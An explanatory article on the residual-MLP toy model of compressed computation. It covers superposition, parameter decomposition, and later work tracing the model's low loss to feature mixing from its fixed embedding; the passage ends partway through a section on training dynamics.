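# The residual-MLP toy model of compressed computation and its use in testing parameter decomposition

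## Why a network with more functions than neurons was needed as a test

The residual-MLP toy model of compressed computation is a small neural network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons. It is trained to apply a simple nonlinear function to each input separately, so it has twice as many functions to compute as neurons to compute them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to test a method that splits a trained network's weights into separate mechanisms. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

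The network did better than 50 neurons seemed to allow, which looked like "computation in superposition", where many functions share the same neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) later traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then argued that a version trained on a different loss does share its neurons in the way the theory describes.

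A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, here the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A hidden layer is a set of neurons between the network's input and output that all receive the same inputs. Their weights form a matrix with one row for each neuron and one column for each input, and a second matrix multiplies their outputs. Without the ReLU, the two matrices would multiply into one, and the network could compute only weighted sums. Each neuron applies the ReLU once, so the number of neurons is the natural measure of how much nonlinear computation a layer can do.

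A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. It responds to only one direction of its input, and its output always lies along one direction. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The rank can't exceed the matrix's shorter side, so a matrix with 50 rows and 100 columns has rank 50 at most.

"Feature" has no settled meaning in this literature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and write that they are not overly attached to the one they had in mind. A toy model avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the features, each of which is one number in the input. A feature is sparse if it is zero on most samples.

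### Storing features and computing with them

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, and since there are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, they overlap slightly. When one feature is active, several others therefore appear weakly active too, an effect they call interference.

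The smallest case has two features and a single dimension. The network stores the first feature minus the second (as a matrix, W = [1, −1]) and recovers the two by taking the ReLU of the stored number and the ReLU of its negative.

| First feature | Second feature | Stored number | Recovered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |

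Recovery is perfect when only one feature is active, but both features are recovered incorrectly when both are active. How much these errors matter depends on how often the features are active together. If each feature is active half the time, independently of the other, both are active in a third of the samples that contain any active feature. If each is active one time in a hundred, that share falls to about one in two hundred, and a network that tolerates occasional errors has stored two features in the space of one.

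Training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense and unequal in importance, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, a network kept all five and laid them out as a regular pentagon. The ReLU at the output is essential to this because it can cut off small or negative interference. A purely linear network gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions.

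So far, the network has only had to store numbers and return them. Whether a layer can also compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons is a separate question. Elhage and colleagues made a first attempt to answer it by training a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. An absolute value takes two ReLUs, one for the positive side and one for the negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features if each neuron served a single feature. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained network used the same neuron for several features and computed more than 20 absolute values. They could not measure how much this sharing helped, because changing the sparsity also changes the task, so the losses can't be compared.

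Hänni, Mendel and colleagues thought the earlier toy models contained too little computation. Their paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), uses a harder task, computing the logical AND of every pair in a set of true-or-false features. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. With 100 features, this takes 4,950 neurons.

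Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtracts one, so that the neuron fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on. A single neuron's output doesn't show which two are on, so to compute the AND of a given pair, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. A third active feature disturbs only a few of those neurons, so the average is nearly right. With a fixed limit on how many features are on at once and a fixed tolerance for error, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. As in the two-feature example, the method depends on sparsity, because turning on many features together disturbs nearly every neuron. The proofs apply to very large networks and true-or-false features, and Hänni and colleagues list both restrictions as limitations.

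Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates to whole networks. They described how to pack many small networks into one large one, provided that only a few of the small ones receive a nonzero input at any time. On their account the number that fits grows roughly with the count of weights in the large network, where one would have expected the count of neurons to set the limit. (A notice of August 2025 on the post warns that some of the mathematics was wrong, though not in a way that changes the main conclusions very much.)

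Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than a network has neurons. The functions share neurons, which relies on few inputs being active at once. This takes many more neurons than storing features in superposition does. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logic, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, while representing m features can take as few as log m. Evidence that a network stores features in superposition is therefore weak evidence that it computes in superposition.

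### Weights as a sum of parts

In Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, the large network's weights are the sum of one set of weights for each small network inside it. They speculated that if real networks share this property, the right optimisation procedure might recover the small networks from the total, and mentioned that Apollo Research, where they worked, was already trying to do this. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues published from Apollo Research, appears to be the result.

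Parameter decomposition tries to split a trained network into parts, each a full set of weights as large as the network itself, ideally with most weights zero. Braun and colleagues want these parts to be faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful means that the parts sum to the network's actual weights. Minimal means that as few parts as possible are needed to reproduce what the network does on any one input. Simple means that each part involves as little machinery as possible, which in practice means low rank and few layers.

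Any two of the three demands are easy to satisfy. If the whole network is treated as a single part, the decomposition is faithful and needs only one part per input, but that part is as complicated as the network itself. If every individual weight is a part, the decomposition is faithful and its parts are as simple as possible, but nearly all of them are needed all the time. The hope is that the network's real mechanisms are the best compromise between all three demands. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has since added a fourth, "mechanistic faithfulness", which requires that removing any combination of the unneeded parts preserve the output.

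Braun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one vector in the space of all weights. Deleting that vector should not change the network's output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

The two-feature example shows why older tools cannot find such parts. Its matrix [1, −1] is the sum of [1, 0] and [0, −1], one part for each feature, and when only the first feature is active, deleting the second part does not change the output. Reading the network neuron by neuron (or, here, dimension by dimension) does not give this split, because the matrix has only one row. Neither does singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces with mutually perpendicular directions. The number of pieces cannot exceed the matrix's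 rank, and [1, −1] has rank one, so the decomposition returns the original matrix as a single piece.

The same happens in the full-size model, where the effective weights from the 100 inputs to the 50 neurons form a 50-by-100 matrix. Singular value decomposition yields at most 50 pieces, because a 50-dimensional space has at most 50 mutually perpendicular directions. Describing the matrix neuron by neuron yields 50 rows, and where features share neurons, each row mixes weights that serve several features. Braun and colleagues grant that such a description is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and that each part does several unrelated jobs.

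The matrix can still be split into 100 rank-one parts, because rank sets only the minimum number of rank-one matrices needed to sum to a given matrix. Each of the 100 columns can be its own matrix, with zeros everywhere else, and the sum is exact. Infinitely many other sets of 100 would also work, but the data give a reason to prefer the columns. When only feature 7 is active, only column 7 has any effect, and the other 99 can be removed. Singular value decomposition uses only the matrix, so it can't take this into account, whereas a parameter decomposition method runs the network on inputs and checks which parts the network can do without.

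A good score on the three aims shows only that a method has met its own criteria, not that it has found the network's mechanisms. In a language model, there is no independent answer to compare the results with. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote to their 2026 paper that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks. Researchers therefore need small networks whose mechanisms they can work out beforehand.

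Braun and colleagues took their first test from Elhage and colleagues, using versions with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10. This test has a simple expected answer, with one part per column of the weight matrix, but it tests storage rather than computation. Braun and colleagues expected networks trained on realistic tasks to often perform more computations than they have neurons. They therefore built a second network that had to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons and was still small enough to check.

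The expected answer was less certain for this network. It seemed natural to look for 100 mechanisms in the input weights, one per function, but what to look for in the output weights was less obvious. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) count the network among their toy models with known mechanisms, but admit that they were originally unsure what the mechanisms in the output weights were.

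### The term "compressed computation"

Braun and colleagues describe their network as very similar to the absolute-value model that Elhage and colleagues had used to show "computation in superposition", but they did not adopt that term because the two might depend on sparsity differently. If a layer can share neurons between functions only because their inputs are rarely active together, its advantage should shrink as more inputs become active at once. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network might depend less on sparsity, in which case it could be doing something subtly different from computation in superposition. They tried to settle the question, but the experiments were more complicated than they had expected, so they left it for future work. To avoid confusion in the meantime, they used the term "compressed computation", which means that a network computes more functions than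 it has neurons, without specifying how.

Researchers distinguish compressed computation from computation in superposition in different ways. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, credits Braun and colleagues with the distinction but reserves "computation in superposition" for computing on features that already overlap in the input, and uses "compressed computation" for the shortage of neurons. In Newgas's experiments on the pairwise AND task, each feature has its own input, which removes most of the difficulty of overlap but leaves the shortage of neurons. Bhagat and colleagues, and later Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, stay closer to the original usage. They use "compressed computation" for the task that Braun and colleagues set, and treat computation in superposition as one way a network might solve it.

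## The network, its inputs and its training labels

Braun and colleagues trained their network to return each of its 100 features plus the ReLU of that feature. The label, meaning the correct value for output i, is

y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)

A feature value of 0.5 should therefore give an output of 1, a value of −0.5 should give −0.5, and an inactive feature should give 0. Each of the 100 outputs should depend only on its own feature.

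The neurons don't have to compute the first term, because a second path carries a copy of the input past them. They only have to add the ReLU term, which means computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

### The inputs

The inputs are random numbers with no meaning outside the experiment. In the decomposition experiments, each feature is active in a given sample with probability 0.01, independently of the others. An active feature takes a value drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and an inactive one is zero.

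A sample contains one active feature on average. About 37% of samples have none, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. Two active features can share a neuron only in that last group.

An active feature is negative half the time, so the ReLU of any given feature is nonzero in only one sample in 200.

### The path from input to output

The network first multiplies the 100 features by W_E, a fixed matrix with 1000 rows and 100 columns. Each column is a random vector of length one and serves as the direction for one feature. (Some of the papers use the transpose of this matrix, so its rows have length one instead.) The result is the residual stream, a vector of 1000 numbers. It is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its feature's value.

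The matrix W_in, with 50 rows and 1000 columns, maps the residual stream to the inputs of the 50 neurons, which apply the ReLU. A second matrix, W_out, maps the 50 results back to a vector of 1000 numbers, which the network adds to the original vector W_E x in the residual stream. This addition is the residual connection. A layer of neurons like this one is often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), hence the name "residual MLP".

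Finally, the network multiplies the residual stream by W_E^T, the transpose of the embedding. Output 42 is thus the dot product of the residual stream with the direction of feature 42, a measure of how far the stream points that way. The whole network is

ŷ = W_E^T W_E x + W_E^T W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x)

Training changes only W_in and W_out, which hold 50,000 weights each. The first term contains neither, so training does not change it. The equation has no bias terms, the constants that many networks add to each neuron's weighted sum. An input of all zeros therefore gives an output of all zeros, which matches the label, so the 37% of samples with no active feature contribute nothing to the loss.

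The effective weights are two matrix products. W_in W_E (50 × 100) connects the features directly to the neurons, and W_E^T W_out (100 × 50) connects the neurons directly to the outputs. Since 100 random directions in 1000 dimensions are linearly independent, a suitable choice of W_in and W_out can produce any effective weights. The network is therefore limited by having only 50 neurons for 100 features, not by the embedding.

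### One active feature

Suppose that x_42 = 1 and every other feature is zero. The label is 2 at output 42 and 0 everywhere else. The residual stream starts out as column 42 of W_E, and its dot product with itself is exactly 1 because the column has length one. The residual path thus supplies half of the label, and the neurons have to supply the other half. Other values of the feature work the same way:

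| Value of x_42 | Label at output 42 | Supplied by the residual path | Left for the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A single neuron could produce the values in the last column exactly. If its effective input weight from feature 42 and its effective output weight to output 42 are both 1, it adds 1 in the first row, 0.5 in the second, and 0 in the other two.

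The other 99 outputs should be zero, but the residual path makes them nonzero. Output 7, for example, receives the dot product of columns 7 and 42, which is almost never exactly zero because the columns point in random directions.

If we choose the axes so that one of the two vectors lies along the first axis, their overlap (the dot product) is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's 1000 coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square has the same average, 1/1000. A typical overlap is therefore the square root of 1/1000, or about 0.03, and is as likely to be negative as positive.

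When x_42 = 1, each of the other 99 outputs is thus about 0.03 too high or too low. These squared errors sum to about 0.1. For comparison, leaving out the ReLU would make output 42 equal to 1 where the label is 2, a squared error of 1.

The errors arise at the readout, because the transpose of W_E is not its inverse. A readout through the pseudoinverse, the matrix that exactly undoes the embedding, would return 1 at output 42 and 0 at all the others. To match the label, the neurons therefore have to cancel the overlaps as well as add the ReLU. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's low loss to this extra requirement.

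### The loss and the training settings

The loss is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the network's output and the label, averaged with equal weight over all 100 outputs and all samples.

When neurons are scarce, this loss can be the same whether a neuron serves one feature or is shared by two. Suppose a single neuron is available for features 7 and 42, only one of them is active, with a value of 1, and the overlaps are negligible. If the neuron serves only feature 42, the squared error is 0 when feature 42 is active and 1 when feature 7 is active, so it averages one half. If the neuron instead reads both features and adds half of its result to each output, the active feature's output is too low by a half and the other output is too high by a half. Each contributes a squared error of one quarter, so the total is also one half.

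So in this simplest arrangement, sharing a neuron between features does not lower the mean squared error. The obvious benchmark is the solution Braun and colleagues call naive, which gives 50 of the features one neuron each and computes their ReLUs exactly, but leaves the other 50 ReLUs uncomputed.

Training used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the size of the update for each weight and also shrinks all weights slightly at every step, here with a weight decay of 0.01. The learning rate, which scales the updates, peaked at 0.003 and declined along a cosine curve. Each update used a batch of 2,048 samples, with a given feature active in about 20 of them and positive in about 10.

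Their list of settings does not include the number of updates. The 40,000 steps listed beside it are for training APD on the finished network. Bushnaq and colleagues repeat these settings in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, also without a step count. When Bhagat and colleagues reproduced the results with an equivalent but simpler network, they kept the batch size and learning rate and trained for 10,000 batches, not counting batches with no active feature. At a feature probability of 0.01, each feature is active roughly 200,000 times in such a run, so if a network fails to learn half of its features, a lack of examples is not the reason.

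### Why the network has this form

A network with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 100 outputs would have the same shortage of neurons without an embedding. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain that the embedding makes the network a harder and more realistic test for parameter decomposition. If each feature had its own input to the layer, splitting W_in into columns would separate the features. With the embedding, W_in has 1000 columns, each with weights that matter to all 100 features, so a decomposition method has to find 100 directions that do not line up with any axis.

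Braun and colleagues kept the embedding fixed because this simplified training and made it easier to calculate the best possible naive solution, which has one feature per neuron. If W_E had been trainable, training could have made the 100 directions all perpendicular, since the space has 1000 dimensions. The overlaps between directions would then not have been fixed, and the naive solution's loss would have depended on the embedding that training produced.

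They chose a width of 1000 because the trained network beat the naive solution there, whereas smaller widths brought more interference and worse performance. In the calculation above, reducing the width to 100 raises a typical overlap from 0.03 to 0.1. For x_42 = 1, the squared errors on the other 99 outputs then add up to about 1, which is as much error as omitting the ReLU altogether would cause.

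Braun and colleagues wanted a network that did better than the naive solution of one feature per neuron, and they picked a width that gave them one. This is reasonable for building a test case, but because the network was selected partly for its advantage, that advantage is weaker evidence about what such networks do in general.

An appendix gives a further reason for the width. When one feature is active, the trained network's other outputs are noisy, and Braun and colleagues checked whether the noise came from the embedding or from the neurons, the part they wanted to study. Most of it came from the neurons at a width of 1000, but not at a width of 100.

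They give no comparable reason for the residual connection when they describe the network. A one-layer network wouldn't need it if the label were just ReLU(x_i), and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later removed it from their version. In networks with several layers, it is clearly useful because it keeps the original features available to every layer.

### The deeper variants

Braun and colleagues also trained a version with two layers. Realistic networks seem to spread some of their representations over several layers, and a method that examines one layer at a time would find only fragments of them. The two-layer network keeps the 100 features, the labels, the width of 1000 and the training settings, but divides the 50 neurons into two layers of 25. If r_1 and r_2 stand for the residual stream after the first and second layers, the computation is

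r_1 = W_E x + W_out,1 ReLU(W_in,1 W_E x)

r_2 = r_1 + W_out,2 ReLU(W_in,2 r_1)

ŷ = W_E^T r_2

The total number of neurons is the same as before, so the shortage is too. Both layers add to the same residual stream, so neurons in different layers can contribute to the ReLU of one feature. The second layer receives r_1, which contains the first layer's results as well as the embedded features, so its neurons can respond to what the first layer has added. The layers are therefore not interchangeable. The expected answer for a decomposition method also changes, because the weights that compute a single function may now lie in four matrices instead of two.

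Bushnaq and colleagues added a three-layer version as a harder test. It has 102 features and 51 neurons, 17 in each layer, which preserves the ratio of two functions per neuron. The width, labels, feature probability and optimiser settings are the same as in the original network.

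## The loss the network reaches and how it treats its features

Braun and colleagues compared their trained network against a baseline, the loss of the naive solution that uses one neuron for each of 50 features.

### The naive loss

Suppose for now that the embedding directions don't overlap, so that the residual path returns every feature exactly and the neurons only have to add the ReLU term. A feature with its own neuron then has no error. For a feature without one, the neurons add 0 where they should add ReLU(x), so the squared error is ReLU(x)². An active feature is uniform between −1 and 1, which makes the average

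½ ∫₋₁¹ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

Negative values add nothing to the error. The average over positive values alone is 1/3, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use as the error of a network that does nothing. The naive solution has an error of 1/6 on half the features and zero on the other half, so its average is 1/12, or 0.0833.

This figure covers only the samples in which a feature is active. The training loss covers all samples, and the naive solution has no error on inactive features. The naive solution's mean squared error is therefore 0.0833 × p, where p is the feature probability. That is 0.00083 at p = 0.01 and 0.0083 at p = 0.1, although the same network handles each active feature equally well in both cases. Dividing the mean squared error by p gives the loss per feature, which for the naive solution is 0.0833 at every p.

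When exactly one feature is active, the loss per feature is the squared error summed over all 100 outputs and averaged over the choice of active feature and its value. The loss can therefore be compared with the network's outputs.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues point out that the benchmark of 0.0833 holds only for clean labels, meaning a task without the mixing that the overlaps introduce, and that the naive solution would otherwise need adjusting. They keep the figure only for comparison with the earlier work. As a rough correction, the overlaps add about 0.1 to the squared error when the active feature equals 1, and x² averages 1/3, so they add about 0.033 on average. A network that used the naive solution and did not correct for the overlaps would therefore have a loss per feature of about 0.116.

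### What the trained network does

The trained network reaches a loss of about 0.06 per feature, more than a quarter below the naive loss of 0.0833, even though its loss includes the errors from the overlaps.

Braun and colleagues looked at the network's output for a single active feature, x_42 = 1. Output 42 was about 1.6 rather than 2.0, so the neurons added about 0.6 instead of 1. As x_42 varied between 0 and 1, output 42 followed the right shape but stayed below the label throughout.

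The paper describes the remaining outputs in this example as "close to 1.0", but this must be a slip for 0, the correct value. If 99 outputs were each wrong by 1, their squared errors would sum to 99. Since the errors shrink with the feature's value, the loss per feature would be about 16.

Braun and colleagues attribute the shortfall at output 42 to the mean squared error. The network could reach 2.0 by scaling up its output weights, but this would also scale up the unwanted amounts that the neurons add to the other outputs. Suppose that at full strength the neurons add exactly 1 to output 42, along with errors at the other outputs whose squares sum to B. If we multiply all the output weights by s and ignore the overlaps, the total squared error is

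(1 − s)² + s²B

The total is smallest at s = 1/(1 + B), which is below 1 whenever B is positive. For B = 2/3, the best s is 0.6, and the total falls from 0.67 at full strength (s = 1) to 0.40. A network that shares neurons and trains on this loss should therefore undershoot, and by more when its features interfere more with each other.

Braun and colleagues repeated the test with each of the 100 features in turn and found approximately the same response every time. The naive solution would instead output 2.0 for 50 of the features and 1.0 for the rest.

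### Which neurons serve a feature

An even response across features could still come from many different arrangements of weights. To see which neurons take part in computing a feature's ReLU, Braun and colleagues defined the *contribution* of a neuron to a feature. It is the effective weight from the feature to the neuron, multiplied by the effective weight from the neuron to that feature's output. For neuron n and feature i,

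contribution = (W_in W_E)_{n,i} × (W_E^T W_out)_{i,n}

The table works this out for feature 42, with made-up weights for four neurons.

| Neuron | Weight from feature 42 | Weight to output 42 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.03 |

When x_42 = 1 and nothing else is active, neuron A receives 0.8, passes it through the ReLU unchanged and adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to output 42. Neurons B and C add 0.15 and 0.05. Neuron D receives −0.1, so its ReLU returns zero and it adds nothing. Together the neurons add 0.6 to the input of 1, so the output is 1.6.

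For a neuron with a positive input weight, the contribution is therefore what the neuron adds to the feature's output when the feature equals 1. This doesn't hold for neuron D, which fires only when feature 42 is negative and then adds a small positive amount that shouldn't be there. The exception matters little in practice, since Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained input weights are mostly non-negative. A more serious limit is that the contribution leaves out what a neuron adds to the other 99 outputs, which is where sharing neurons between features causes errors.

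In the naive solution, each of the 50 served features would get a contribution of 1 from one neuron and zero from the other 49. In the trained network, several neurons contribute substantially to each feature, and the same neurons contribute to several features. In the equivalent network that Bhagat and colleagues trained, the contributions to each feature add up to around 70% of the full ReLU.

### Why this looked like 100 functions from 50 neurons

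It seemed that a network computing only 50 ReLUs could not achieve a loss below 0.0833. The trained network did, and no group of 50 features stood out in its outputs or weights. This suggested that it computed all 100 functions imperfectly by sharing neurons. Braun and colleagues therefore presented it as a model that performs more computations than it has neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues were a little more cautious, writing that the model "seems to achieve a better loss" by using multiple neurons for each function.

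The even treatment of features is good evidence that they share neurons, but it can't explain the low loss. Sharing a neuron between two features that are never active together does not lower the mean squared error. The same holds for all 100 features when each sample has one active feature and clean labels.

We can see why by setting each feature to 1 in turn and recording what the neurons add to the 100 outputs as one column of a matrix. A perfect layer would produce the 100-by-100 identity matrix, which has a 1 for each feature's own output and zeros elsewhere. But every column is a weighted sum of the same 50 columns of output weights, so the matrix has rank at most 50. By the Eckart–Young theorem, which gives the smallest possible error of a lower-rank approximation, its squared errors relative to the identity sum to at least 50. That is an average of at least one half per feature, which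 the naive solution matches exactly because it is perfect on 50 features and off by 1 on the others. For other positive values of x, the minimum error is x² times as large. Averaging over the whole interval multiplies one half by 1/6, which gives 0.0833 again.

Sharing neurons can therefore equal the naive loss on such samples but never beat it. Bhagat and colleagues also trained their network on samples with exactly one active feature, and it behaved much like those trained at p = 0.01 or below. So they looked for another explanation for the loss of 0.06, and found it in how the embedding mixes features.

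In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the general lesson that beating a baseline loss does not show what mechanism a network uses. They recommend examining the error on each feature, intervening on the network and explaining its weights explicitly. Braun and colleagues had done part of this by examining individual features and neuron contributions, but they lacked a test that separated the ReLU task from the errors of the embedding.

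### Sparse and dense solutions

Bhagat and colleagues trained networks at many different feature probabilities, tested each across the whole range, and found two kinds of solution. The inference also relied on there being only one kind.

| | Sparse solution | Dense solution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature probability in training | up to about 0.05 | from about 0.2 |
| Response to single features | similar for all 100 | strong for about half, very weak for the rest |
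| Neurons per feature | several | one for each of 50 features |
| Share of the ReLU supplied | around 70% for every feature | nearly 100% for 50 features |
| Where it beats 0.0833 | on sparse inputs | on dense inputs |

Braun and colleagues studied the sparse solution, at p = 0.01. It performs worse when more features are active, as expected when features share neurons. If a neuron reads features 7 and 42 with weights of 1, and their values are 0.8 and −0.6, the neuron receives 0.2 instead of 0.8. It then contributes a quarter as much to feature 7's output as it would if feature 42 were inactive. Such collisions are uncommon at p = 0.01 but very frequent at p = 0.2, where an average sample has 20 active features.

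In the dense solution, which is nearly the naive solution, 50 features each have their own neuron, so other features can't interfere with their ReLUs in this way. The dense solution's loss per feature stays constant on sparse inputs as p changes, but falls below 0.0833 on dense inputs. Bhagat and colleagues wanted to know how it achieves this lower loss.

### How the dense solution imitates a bias

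A network that can't compute a feature's ReLU can still approximate its average. The mean of ReLU(x_i) over all samples is p/4, since the feature is active with probability p, positive half of the time, and 0.5 on average when positive. Adding a constant p/4 to the output of every ignored feature would therefore lower the squared error. The network has no bias terms to supply this constant, but Bhagat and colleagues proposed that it uses its neurons to approximate one. If all 50 neurons have the same small positive weight to the output of an ignored feature, that output receives a fixed fraction of their summed activations. When many features are active, this sum varies fairly little from sample to sample, so it serves as an approximate constant.

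With clean labels we can calculate how much this helps. Let S be the sum of the 50 neurons' outputs, each neuron computing the ReLU of its own feature, and let c be the weight from every neuron to the output of an ignored feature j. The squared error at that output averages

E[(ReLU(x_j) − cS)²]

where E stands for the average over samples. Since S does not depend on x_j, the best weight is

c = E[ReLU(x_j)] E[S] / E[S²]

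and it lowers the error by (E[ReLU(x_j)] E[S])² / E[S²]. Here E[ReLU(x_j)] is p/4, E[S] is 12.5p, and E[S²] is about 8.33p + 153p². Dividing by p and averaging over the ignored and the served features gives these losses:

| Feature probability p | Loss per feature with the best offset | Reduction from 0.0833 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0833 | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.078 | 6% |
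| 0.5 | 0.069 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.053 | 36% |

The offset is useless at p = 0.01 because S varies too much relative to its mean to act as a constant. In 78% of samples, none of the 50 served features is positive, so S is zero. In the other 22%, S is added to 50 outputs, nearly all of which should be unaffected. At p = 1, by contrast, S averages 12.5 with a standard deviation of only about 2.3.

Bhagat and colleagues built this "naive + offset" network by hand and searched for the best weight at each feature probability. In the dense regime, its loss matched or beat that of networks trained on clean labels. They did not test it with the mixing from the embedding, though they saw the same behaviour in the trained networks with and without that mixing. They consider the dense solution not particularly interesting and unrelated to computation in superposition, since a simple bias accounts for the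 gain.

The hand-built network is still useful as a second baseline, because it improves on the naive solution without computing any more ReLUs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later used it this way for networks trained at p = 0.02. Its loss was about 7% below the naive solution's, but they measured the fourth power of the error instead of the square, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

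### Why the earlier tests missed the difference

Braun and colleagues had also trained networks at several feature probabilities, but they tested each network only at the probability used in its training. A curve through these results uses a different network at every point, so it can't show how any one network responds when its inputs become denser. The networks at the sparse end of the curve share their neurons among all 100 features, while those at the dense end have one neuron for each of 50 features.

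The network's creators chose the name "compressed computation" because they suspected that their network depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition would. When Bhagat and colleagues gave denser inputs to a network trained on sparse ones, its performance fell and it lost its advantage over the naive solution. The network does depend on sparsity, so that reason for doubting that it computes in superposition was mistaken. But the dependence is only weak evidence for computation in superposition, because any solution with shared neurons would suffer from collisions, regardless of why sharing was worthwhile.

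## How the embedding mixes features and lowers the loss

The residual path returns what Braun and colleagues called a "noisy identity", so the neurons have to cancel its errors as well as add the ReLU. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* shows that the network beats the naive loss of 0.0833 because of this extra task.

### What the neurons have to compute

Subtracting the residual path's output from the label leaves what the neurons have to supply:

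x + ReLU(x) − W_E^T W_E x = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_E^T W_E

The mixing matrix M is 100 by 100. The entry in row i and column j is the amount of feature j that the neurons have to add to output i. The diagonal is zero because every column of W_E has length one. Each off-diagonal entry is the negative of the overlap between two embedding directions, so M is symmetric. A typical off-diagonal entry is about 0.032 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

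The ReLU term is zero for negative inputs, but the mixing term applies to both signs. If directions 7 and 42 overlap by 0.03, then to cancel the mixing, the neurons have to add −0.03 to output 7 when x_42 = 1 and 0.03 when x_42 = −1.

The label noise that Bhagat and colleagues describe does not vary from sample to sample, because the experimenter draws W_E once and then keeps it fixed. M therefore stays the same throughout training, and the network can learn it.

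The rewritten task needs neither the embedding nor the residual path. Bhagat and colleagues replaced the original network with a plain layer of 50 neurons,

ŷ = W_out ReLU(W_in x)

and trained it on ReLU(x) + Mx. Its two matrices play the part of the original network's effective weights and hold 5,000 numbers each instead of 50,000. For the same effective weights, the two networks make exactly the same error on every input. The simpler one has a great practical advantage, which is that M no longer has to come from an embedding. The experimenter can put in any matrix, or none.

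### Replacing the mixing matrix

Bhagat and colleagues compared four choices of M.

| Mixing matrix | Construction | Result on sparse inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | I − W_E^T W_E for a random W_E | Reproduces the original network's behaviour, with the lowest loss |
| Random | Independent normal entries with mean zero | Beats the naive loss, with a similar profile |
| Symmetric random | Random entries, mirrored across the diagonal | Matches the embedding almost exactly |
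| Zero | Clean labels, ReLU(x) only | Does not beat the naive loss |

The random matrices are unrelated to any embedding, so the advantage does not depend on the detailed geometry of W_E, though it does require some mixing. Bhagat and colleagues reason that if computation in superposition explained the network's low loss, its loss on clean labels should also be below the naive loss.

The result with M = 0 shows that the advantage comes from the mixing, but it can't show that 50 neurons are unable to share 100 ReLUs usefully. By the rank argument given earlier, no network with 50 neurons can get a squared error below the naive loss on clean labels when one feature is active at a time, so a network that did compute in superposition would fail this test too. That is a reason to try another loss, as later work did.

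In some of these experiments, training adjusted the scale of M together with the weights, which is a convenient way to find the scale at which a matrix of a given kind helps most. Adjusting M changes the labels to suit the network, so this method would make no sense if the aim were to perform a given task.

Bhagat and colleagues also varied the scale of M by drawing its entries from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and training networks at values of σ from 0 to 0.08. The loss started at the naive level, fell as σ increased to about 0.03, almost linearly at first, and rose again at larger values. If the mixing only made the task harder for a network that computed 100 ReLUs well, increasing σ should have raised the loss from the start.

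Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later confirmed the result for clean labels in separate runs. They removed the residual path, which makes M zero, and trained on the squared error with about 40 times as many samples as Bhagat and colleagues had used. Their network still learned half of the features and ignored the rest, so too little training probably doesn't explain the result. They got the same result when they restored the embedding but not the residual path. An imperfect readout therefore causes the mixing only when the residual path sends the features through it.

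### Whether the mixing only helped training

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and can settle on a solution that is not the best available. Another possible explanation for these results was therefore that a solution with shared neurons also had a low loss on clean labels, but training could not reach it from random starting weights. If so, the mixing would help training find the solution but would not cause its low loss.

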